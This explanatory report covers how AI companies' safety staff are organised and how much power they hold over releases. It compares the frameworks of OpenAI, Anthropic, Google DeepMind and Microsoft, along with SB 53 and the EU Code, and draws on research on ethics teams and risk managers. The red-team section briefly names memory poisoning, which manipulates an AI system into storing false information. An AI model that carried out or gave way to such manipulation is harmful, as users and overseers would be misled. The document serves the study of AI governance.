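# When AI Companies Listen to Their Safety Staff: Responsible AI Teams and the Problem of Deference

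## What do AI safety staff do, and what does it mean to defer to them?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to find out how their products could cause harm and to limit it. Some check whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. Others test whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. "Safety staff" refers to all of them.

Safety staff rarely make the final decisions about a product. Executives decide whether to release it and engineers decide how to build it, and both must also consider deadlines and competitors. Much of what safety staff achieve therefore depends on executives and engineers following advice they could ignore.

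The occupation is young. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Studies from before 2023 often describe lone advocates who tested for bias on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Later studies increasingly describe formal jobs, such as AI ethics specialist or responsible AI engineer.

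### The kinds of safety staff

Product reviewers examine a product before customers get it. Most of them belong to a responsible AI team, which reviews a company's AI products for harms such as unfairness, privacy loss or unsafe output, usually from outside the product team. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one such process. An employee who wants to release a generative AI feature answers a few factual questions, and an internal system then selects the requirements that apply. A product gets a closer "sensitive use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. It also handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases, about a quarter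 of all it has handled since 2019.

Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses before outsiders do. Microsoft's red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. One of its specialities is memory poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a system into storing false information in its memory. Red teamers report the failures they find, and somebody else decides whether those failures are bad enough to delay a release.

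Alignment researchers try to train models to pursue what their developers intend. Preparedness researchers measure how dangerous a model's abilities have become. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, SiliconANGLE (2025) listed the duties as developing threat models (accounts of who could do what harm with the system), testing the system's capabilities, and setting risk thresholds. The head of preparedness is responsible for OpenAI's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out which safeguards are required at each level of dangerous capability and who decides.

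Policy staff write the company's internal rules and deal with governments, but companies divide this work differently. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, its Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide policy, reviews sensitive cases and helps shape public policy. Anthropic announced in March 2026 that it was grouping its Frontier Red Team with its researchers on social and economic effects in a new Anthropic Institute, and kept Public Policy as a separate team. The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

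Banks and other large firms also employ internal auditors, who check the work of managers and other risk staff and report shortcomings to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) found that most big technology companies had an internal audit team but often neglected AI's risks to society, while medium-sized research labs usually had no such team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) still described the checking of frontier AI as largely confined to narrow technical areas.

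### Where they sit

A company can put its safety staff in a central unit, inside the product teams, or under the head of research. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* surveyed twelve experts. Half agreed that responsible AI management should be centralised, but eleven described some mixture when they explained their answers. Microsoft, for example, has a central office that writes the standard and handles the hard cases, and "champions" in the product groups who help with daily implementation. A central unit can hold every team to one standard. Staff inside a product team hear about problems sooner, but they may answer to a manager who wants to release the product.

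In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams under research, and they began reporting to a new Vice President of Research and Safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, argued that safety work would get an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Both views can be true, since the move could let safety staff learn about a problem months earlier but leave them less able to insist on a response.

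Such arrangements can change quickly. By August, the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team and divided the work by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

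### What counts as deference

Deferring to someone means acting on their judgement because it is theirs, when one would otherwise have decided differently. Both conditions must hold.

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot for pharmacies on 1 March. A reviewer finds that it sometimes quotes adult doses for children, and she asks for a two-week delay. The executive in charge has already decided to wait until the middle of March because the ordering system is not ready, so he agrees at once. The reviewer gets the delay she asked for, but she has not influenced the decision.

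Now suppose that he wants to keep the date because he has read the test transcripts and thinks the problem is minor. He defers to the reviewer if he moves the launch anyway because she is worried and knows these failures better than he does. He defers in part if he releases the chatbot on 1 March but has it pass every question about children to a human pharmacist. How much he has deferred then depends on what he would have done if left alone, and on whether the reviewer really needed two weeks or had asked for more than she expected to get. If he releases the chatbot unchanged, with her objection on file, his decision is an override, which means going ahead against the recorded advice of safety staff.

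The outcome is evidence about deference only if the executive and the safety staff wanted different things. But an outsider can't distinguish an executive who had already decided to delay the product from one who gave way to the safety staff, because in both cases the company held a safety review and released the product two weeks late.

Rule-following, courtesy and persuasion can all look like deference. If a company rule forbids any release without the reviewer's signature, an executive who waits for it may still think she is quite wrong. He is following the rule, and would do the same for any reviewer. Courtesy is even easier to mistake for deference because it can involve a lot of visible activity. The executive may invite the reviewer to the launch meeting, thank her and pay for a follow-up study, but still keep his launch date. Persuasion is the hardest to distinguish from deference.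 If the transcripts convince him that the chatbot is dangerous, he is acting on the evidence rather than on her word. Most real warnings involve both persuasion and deference. An executive can check for himself that the chatbot gave a wrong dose on Tuesday, but he has to trust the reviewer that many more such errors will turn up in use.

The reviewer has to persuade engineers as well as executives. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes research in which Sanna Ali interviewed 25 technology employees, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Some described product teams that would not work with the ethics staff at all, and others described managers who turned down a request to delay a launch. Executives and engineers have different reasons for refusing. An executive weighs what the company loses by holding back or restricting a system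 against the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and bad publicity. An engineer has a separate deadline to meet and may care more about whether the reviewer understands the system. An executive can order a two-week delay but cannot as easily make engineers spend that time looking for errors that nobody has reported yet.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic account of why someone with the right to decide would let a subordinate decide instead. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide under a rule or an organisation chart, from real authority, which is actual control over what happens. When the boss knows less than the subordinate, the subordinate can hold real authority while the boss keeps formal authority.

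In their model a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that nobody would pick one blind. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. The boss's best project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their aims agree. A boss who has learned the facts picks her own favourite. A boss who has not learned them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because *αB* is better than nothing and better than a guess. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

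*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*.

The second term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority, which occur with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. If the boss learns the facts 20 per cent of the time and the subordinate 90 per cent, the subordinate effectively decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases, even though the boss holds the formal right to decide in all of them.

This theory sounds encouraging for safety staff, who usually know more than executives about how a model fails. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company's leaders can approve or reject an internal safety group's recommendations. If the theory is right, leaders without time to study a recommendation would mostly approve it.

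But the result holds only if the boss is uninformed and her aims are not too far from the subordinate's. An executive may well suspect that a reviewer cares too little about the downsides of delay. In the basic model, an uninformed boss also never expects to lose by approving a proposal. Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote that if one of the possible proposals would lose her money, she can withhold approval until the subordinate supplies checkable information that rules it out. A two-week delay has an obvious downside, so executives are likely to ask for proof.

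The model is also hard to apply to AI companies because it has one subordinate with one proposal. The executive in the pharmacy case has at least two subordinates, a product manager who proposes to launch and a reviewer who proposes to wait. Even if he tends to approve what better-informed people propose, he still has to choose between them. Urgency probably helps the product manager. In the model, a boss investigates less when the decision is urgent, because investigating delays the product, and less scrutiny favors the launch.

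A boss may also know enough to overrule a subordinate and still hold back. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this forbearance from rubber-stamping. Frequent overruling discourages staff from finding things out, so a patient boss may cultivate a reputation for interfering only on important matters. Forbearance gives safety staff limited reassurance, since it covers matters less important to the boss. If an executive gives way over the wording of a warning label, that is little evidence of what he would do about a major release.

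### Why deference is hard to observe

Whether an executive deferred to safety staff depends on what he would have done without their advice, and people rarely record that. Microsoft's figure of 450 sensitive-use reviews covers only the number of cases handled. To measure deference, we would need to know how many of the products changed, and in how many of those cases the product team had wanted something else.

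Academic research also has trouble showing whether safety staff changed a decision. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. A reviewer can tell an interviewer that her manager agreed to a delay, but she is poorly placed to say what he would have done if she had kept quiet.

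Some of the most effective caution probably leaves no trace. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes firms where a central governance team decides which AI ideas the company should pursue. If such a team talks colleagues out of an idea within a week of its being proposed, there will be no product, launch date or dispute for anyone to study later.

Silence among safety staff has the opposite effect, making a company look more deferential than it is. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, since people don't propose what they know will be rejected. In their model, subordinates also put less effort into investigating when the boss is more likely to impose her own choice. A company with no recorded overrides may therefore have executives who always listen,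 or reviewers who have learned which requests to drop.

The public mostly hears about conflict. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) named four people who had left senior safety, alignment or ethics posts at OpenAI. Newspapers don't list the launch dates that companies moved without a dispute. Even when a company publicly holds back, it can be impossible to tell who was responsible. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a threshold the company calls critical. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI did not say who had made the decision.

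The net effect of these distortions can't be calculated. Lost records and the greater attention given to conflict make deference look rarer than it is, while self-censorship makes it look more common. The most useful evidence is a dated record of what the executive intended before safety staff spoke, together with what he did afterwards. Companies seldom publish such records voluntarily.

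## What formal power do safety staff have over a release?

At the largest AI developers, safety staff can usually recommend against a release, but executives make the final decision. The companies set out their procedures in safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers that have published a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These frameworks cover extreme risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Other company rules, such as Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews, cover smaller harms.

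Most frameworks create a release gate, a point at which a system may not go forward until a named person or body approves. If safety staff control the gate, they have a veto. They may instead have only a right to be heard, which means executives must hear their advice before deciding. A right of appeal would let them take a rejected objection to someone above those executives, such as the board.

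### OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. Staff write up the test results in one report and the safeguards in another.

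Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI expects the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.

The group has less than a full right to be heard, because leaders can also decide without it. Under the framework, it cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by withholding its advice. Leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted that the framework did not name the members.

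The group does make the final decision on whether the framework applies to an ambiguous case. That could matter if a product team describes a new model as a minor update and the group thinks it needs a full review.

The board has much more power. It can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from executives. In September 2024 OpenAI also gave the committee authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and its responsibilities include the commercial business. But its members are directors rather than safety staff, and the Safety Advisory Group has no right under the framework to appeal to them.

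Directors also have a legal reason to listen. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not profit, in safety and security decisions. That duty applies only to directors, however, and the chief executive can delegate the first decision to someone who is not a director.

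OpenAI keeps an internal record of the Safety Advisory Group's conclusions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. It also promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but not to disclose when its leaders override the group's advice. The public could therefore read a full explanation of a release without learning of an override.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified a model as Critical for the first time.

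### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, internal experts write a Risk Report on the company's models, and other staff comment on weaknesses in the analysis. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

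The officer's duties include approving relevant development and release decisions. This seems to amount to a veto, since a release needs two approvals, but the policy doesn't say what happens if the two approvers disagree. It also doesn't require the officer to be independent of the research or product teams. An officer who also ran research would have a veto over their own projects, which is different from safety staff having one.

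Experts below the officer have only a right to be heard, though their objections are shared more widely than at OpenAI. After approving a report, the chief executive and the officer must send it, with the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. At least 200 employees also receive the report without redactions. A director can therefore see that an expert objected, but normally only after the decision.

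The trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic can't choose the reviewer without the trust's approval. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a separate timetable, not with each new model. But when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

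### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a clear condition for release but does not specify who decides whether a model meets it. Once a model reaches one of the framework's danger levels, the company will release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For models that could speed up AI research or evade human control, the same rule covers high-risk uses inside Google.

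Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. It also describes a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that works alongside the forum. The framework does not make clear whether safety staff could outvote anybody. Its governance section is a single paragraph that mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, called that section thin.

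Under Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025, staff test a model before and after adding safeguards. They send the results to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates, with a written case that the safeguards have reduced the risk to a low or medium level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The burden of proof is on those who want to release the model, which helps cautious staff, but the officers decide whether the case is good enough to approve the model.

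| Company | Who decides | Who else can intervene | Formal power of safety staff | Record of an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Board and its safety committee | Advice, which leaders need not wait for | Internal record of the advice; no duty to publish a disagreement |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, whose approval is necessary in some cases | Apparent veto for the officer; right to comment for other experts | Staff comments go to the board and trust; no duty to publish them |
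| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Not specified | Unclear | No stated rule |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | Board, through general oversight | Advice | Written case goes to the officers; no stated duty to publish a disagreement |

None of the four frameworks gives safety staff a formal right to appeal to the board when they lose an argument about a release. Employees can report rule violations with some protection from retaliation, but an executive who reads their advice and rejects it usually hasn't broken any rules.

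### When a rival releases first

Some frameworks let a developer ask less of itself when a competitor has been less careful. OpenAI's April 2025 clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
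- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI would still need safeguards, and they would have to be better than its rival's. Safety experts were divided over the new framework.

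The argument for such a clause rests on marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents little harm by holding back a similar one, and its customers lose a useful product. The argument depends on the two models being close substitutes, because a model that is slightly more reliable, or that reaches ten times as many people, may add a good deal of risk.

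The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. The condition offers less protection against a company without such a rule, which could keep lowering the standard that OpenAI has to beat.

The clause also weakens safety staff's position in arguments with executives. Their main advantage is knowing how their own company's model fails, but they may know no more than anyone else about a rival's safeguards. And if leaders lower the requirement first, a release that would have been an override now complies with the rules.

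The competitor clause remained in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI was applying on 1 September 2026, though the planned rewrite could change it. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has no such clause, but it does not replace the older document. When the newer one appeared in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

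Even if the clause were removed, the Safety Advisory Group would still consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework's three conditions apply to changes in the required safeguards, not to this judgement. A rival's release could therefore make a model look acceptable without any public announcement.

Google DeepMind handles competitors in much the same way. When it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weak safeguards. It does not have to announce this or stay ahead of the rival. For models that could accelerate AI research, DeepMind can make this comparison when deciding how to secure the model itself, but the comparison is not on its list of considerations for release safeguards.

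At Anthropic, a release is harder to approve when the company uses a rival's behaviour to justify it. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can describe industry-wide risk as unacceptably high in these reports and still go ahead. The extra approval matters most in that situation, because the company would be releasing a model into a market it considered too dangerous.

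Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in 2026, also makes some promises that are stricter when competitors are far behind or careful. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it promises to delay until its safety matches theirs. If a close rival is careless, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one.

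### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and the internal governance that ensures staff carry out the process.

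The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, and violations can bring civil penalties of up to $1 million each. It does not require a company to appoint a chief risk officer, give safety staff a minimum budget or let them block a release. A company that promises its reviewers a veto could therefore break the law by ignoring it, but if the company promises only a chance to comment, the law protects only that chance.

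It therefore matters which document a commitment appears in. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix for details of who decides. It is uncertain whether departing from that appendix would count as a violation, because OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework partly to go beyond its legal duties.

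The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes much further into the organisation chart. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed it. The Code's safety chapter asks companies to divide responsibility for the most serious risks among different people:

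- A board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process. This person must not also run the research or product work that produces the risk.
- An internal auditor or someone in a similar role checks whether the process works.

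Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The information requirement may be the most useful, because even a well-paid reviewer can't find much without access to the model. The Code also calls for the staff who assess risks to have enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.

In July 2026, OpenAI put safety under a Vice President of Research and Safety. Someone who runs research does not fit the Code's description of an independent monitor, but OpenAI could comply by giving the monitoring role to another executive. Its public Frontier Governance Framework gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU, but does not name a monitoring executive.

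Even the Code does not give safety staff a veto. It makes it harder for a company to deny them adequate resources or put them entirely under the people they assess, but executives can still reject a well-researched warning.

### Advice or a veto

The case for keeping safety staff as advisers is that someone has to weigh all the consequences of a release. A delay can leave customers with a less secure older model or let a more careless competitor get ahead. The chief executive is responsible for all of this, while safety staff are responsible mainly for accidents. Reviewers who are blamed for every bad release but never for a needless delay have good reason to object too often.

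Advice has the opposite weakness, because executives can decide every time that something else outweighs it. There is always a deadline or a competitor, and each decision to go ahead can look reasonable on its own. Executives also have reason to undervalue harm to people outside the company.

A made-up example shows how an executive can make the wrong decision even when they agree with safety staff on the facts. Suppose a release has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a delay that costs $20 million would remove the danger. The expected harm is 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the company should wait. But if the company would pay for only 30 per cent of the harm, its own expected loss is $15 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. An executive who considers only the company's finances will override advice to wait.

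If the possible harm is instead $200 million, the expected harm falls to $10 million. That is less than the $20 million cost of delay, so the company should release. But a reviewer who gives the cost of delay only a quarter of its true weight will count it as $5 million and veto the release.

The better arrangement therefore depends on which bias is larger. For an ordinary product fault, lawsuits and lost customers may make the company bear most of the cost, so advice may be enough. The case for a veto is strongest for a catastrophe, where the company could pay for only a small part of the damage because it can't lose more than it is worth.

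A veto could also lead to better-informed decisions. If Aghion and Tirole are right, reviewers who can't be overruled have more reason to look for problems. But product teams may tell a reviewer less if she can stop their launch.

A company could combine the two by letting the chief executive override safety staff only after giving written reasons to the board. The executive would still make the decision, but would have to defend it while there was still time to change it. Anthropic's procedure is similar, but the board usually receives the objections after the decision.

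Any of these powers is weaker if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it. OpenAI's leaders choose the Safety Advisory Group's members every year, and Anthropic's policy does not specify who can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer. A reviewer who can veto a release but could easily be dismissed may get to use the veto only once, or may save it for a case so extreme that others would already have agreed to stop the release.

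## Do safety staff have to help the business in order to be heard?

Safety staff who can't block a release have to persuade other people to spend time and money on their advice, and they often fail. In a review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention companies giving responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in the earliest studies, from 2019, and in studies from 2025.

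The work became much better established over the same period. Studies published since 2023 more often describe formal jobs, regular fairness testing, compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards. Some employees have performance targets for documenting how a model behaves.

A company can add all these procedures and still neglect the work, because procedures don't come with time or money. Practitioners in several studies had to fit their tests into schedules and budgets that product teams set, and some managed only a superficial check for bias. Leaders often pushed back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups found it even harder to make room for this work because they were struggling to survive.

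These findings come mostly from interviews with practitioners or, in 28 of the studies, surveys of them. The figure of 120 is the number of papers that mention the problem, so we can't tell from it what share of companies have the problem. Many of the interviewees would benefit if companies spent more on responsible AI, and staff in almost any support department would probably say that their employer neglects them. But practitioners have made this complaint for six years and across many industries, so it is hard to dismiss as coming from only a few unlucky teams.

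Product teams may ignore advice for reasons other than neglect. More than 120 studies also found that practitioners, including those whose job was responsible AI, lacked expertise or training. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. A product manager who ignores such results might care about fairness but doubt that the reviewer can explain them.

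### How staff without authority change products

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) asked why ethics staff met with so much goodwill but still struggled to change products. Besides the 25 interviews already described, they spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. They approached more than 150 people for the interviews, but many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

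Launch dates caused much of the difficulty safety staff had in being heard. Leaders set the dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and staff. A former employee of a large company recalled that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams felt they had no time for them before the launch. Reviewers had better experiences when teams consulted them during product design, but teams often came to them only after training the model, when any serious change would have to be rushed.

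Companies also rewarded employees for raising a few main metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving the platform alone would lose more money than slowing it down. He never saw proof that strong while he was there. The company would keep pursuing engagement until somebody could show with data that this was a mistake, but its data systems were poorly suited to showing it.

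Frequent reorganisations cut reviewers off from colleagues who knew what earlier teams had tried, and broke up relationships that had taken time to build. One intern had three bosses in three months. Product managers probably suffer less because they keep their authority when their colleagues change. Reviewers without authority have to build up goodwill again with each new group.

Some reviewers also took personal risks. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work later left it. He expected to be the one to discover a serious problem around the time of a launch, and to have to blow the whistle without any protection. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to face such pressure.

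Other colleagues may not have known that these teams existed. Ali and her co-authors contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers can't weigh advice from a team they have never heard of, so some reviewers may have had no chance to persuade them.

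For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer looked more closely at what happened to the products, interviewing 26 US-based professionals from eight technology companies between February and July 2023. These people had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixes can disrupt colleagues' plans in ways that measurements need not, such as by removing a feature or delaying a launch. One team got a fairness measure into the system its company used for testing product changes, but found it harder to get colleagues to act on the results.

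An applied scientist said that one company's ethics team had three months before a major launch, and summed up the team's instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

The staff did win some changes, partly by choosing their problems carefully. They worked on heavily used products, where they could show they had helped many people, and on easy fixes in products that attracted less attention. They built tools that several teams could use. They also learned to describe ethical problems as legal risks or as faults in the product. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees almost never said "fairness" to product teams, and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product.

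Ethics staff had more power than usual during crises such as elections, public unrest or damaging press coverage, when product teams let them move fast and make more drastic changes. Some of these changes lasted. One engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during high-risk periods, and it led to a broader project on sensitive content. Staff lost the extra authority once the crisis passed.

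Even successful teams depended on a few senior supporters. Several people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study and some after their interviews. A reviewer who knows they could be laid off has a reason to keep producing results that executives value.

Both studies describe the industry in about 2022 and 2023. The 2026 review shows that the conflict over priorities continued after companies had created more formal jobs and procedures. It also includes a study in which a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. These findings suggest that awareness and procedures have improved faster than reviewers' ability to win arguments that would cost the company money.

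This is less clear for the companies that build the most powerful models. Most studies in the review concern older predictive systems, such as software that scores people or ranks content. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they suspect the pace and stakes create different pressures. Leaders who have published a safety framework might listen more closely to a warning about biological weapons than to one about biased recommendations. But they also risk more on each release, so they could lose far more by acting on an objection.

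### Why business arguments work on executives

Deng and colleagues list four ways a reviewer could persuade teams and leaders to support responsible AI work. The reviewer can make the work easier, point to long-term profit and reputation, show that customers want it, or show that the law requires it.

Making the work easier removes a reason to refuse. Whatever engineers think of fairness, they don't have to learn a new program or book a meeting to see a fairness score that appears beside the usual performance figures. Executives have little to decide if a fix takes an afternoon, because it won't move the launch date. But better software won't help much with problems that can only be solved by collecting a new set of training data or abandoning the product.

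Safety staff can argue that responsible products are profitable in the long term because they keep customers' trust, protect the brand and reduce future legal costs. Executives are used to thinking in these terms, and many practitioners told researchers that this argument was one of their main ways of winning over leaders. But the benefits are distant and hard to prove. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees compared ethics work with a proposal that could add 20 per cent to the company's main goal by the end of the third quarter. A reviewer who prevents a scandal can't offer a figure or a date for the benefit, and nobody sees the scandal she prevented.

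Customer demand is more immediate because an executive can connect it to a particular contract. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining how AI systems reach their results gained support once teams saw that customers wanted it. But the customer may not be the person at risk. An employer who buys a hiring tool might care mostly about speed, and the applicants the tool wrongly rejects can't put pressure on the seller by cancelling a contract.

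Regulation was the most effective argument reported in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives. Companies already have legal departments with the standing to insist, and executives can picture a fine or a lawsuit more easily than a diffuse harm to society. Regulation can also influence companies before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues found that companies often wrote policies and hired staff because they expected regulation.

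Reliance on the law also narrows what safety staff work on. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said their teams' goals had shifted towards legal compliance, leaving too few resources for explaining how systems work or giving users more control. One worried that the team was now doing right by the company and the regulators but not by the product's users.

These arguments work by changing what the executive expects the company to gain or lose. In the earlier example of a release that might do $1 billion of harm, the company would have paid for only 30 per cent of the damage, so going ahead made financial sense. A likely fine or a lost customer raises that percentage, while an easier fix lowers the cost of caution. A reviewer has far fewer of these arguments to make when the harm falls on outsiders who can't sue and don't buy the product. A product manager who worked on fairness told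 Ahlawat and colleagues that, without a legal risk, there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it seriously hurt the product's results.

An executive who accepts a reviewer's business argument hasn't necessarily deferred to her. Suppose she recommends clearer explanations in a loan product, and he agrees because a large bank has asked for them. He would have agreed as quickly if a salesperson had suggested it. The customers may benefit, but his decision doesn't show that he would trust her judgement about a danger no client had mentioned.

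### Useful risk managers at two banks

Banks employed risk managers long before technology companies employed AI ethicists, and some risk managers have the same difficulty getting attention. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two UK banks for five years, studying how they built relationships with decision makers and how they adopted, used and reworked tools ("toolmaking"). The researchers argue that earlier accounting research had explained experts' influence by their place in the organisation and their personal connections, and had paid too little attention to their tools.

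*How experts gain influence*, a magazine article by the same researchers, Mikes, Hall and Millo, compares the two banks under the names Saxon and Anglo. It reports that their risk groups had equal influence in theory, but that in practice Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialities. The article names four skills that help experts compete for top managers' limited attention: trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation. Trailblazing means finding new opportunities to use one's expertise, as Kingbridge Centre's *Gaining Influence* explains. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four skills, and Anglo's in only some.

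An invented example may show why a tool could matter so much. A risk manager writes a one-page form on which lenders must state, before every large loan, whether the borrower could still pay if interest rates rose by three percentage points. The lenders now have to consider her question even at loan meetings she doesn't attend. If she had built a complicated model that only her own team could run, the lenders would have had to come to her for the answer, and busy people might not have bothered.

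The form ensures that her question comes up in the meeting, but the lenders still decide what to do with the answer. They may also learn which answers avoid a delay. The fairness measure that ethics staff added to their company's testing system had much the same limitation.

It is hard to know how much the four skills contributed to Saxon's success because, with only two banks to compare, many other differences could explain it. Saxon's risk managers may have become better at teamwork because senior managers were already inviting them to important meetings. A risk group can also take part in decisions throughout a bank without preventing the losses it exists to prevent.

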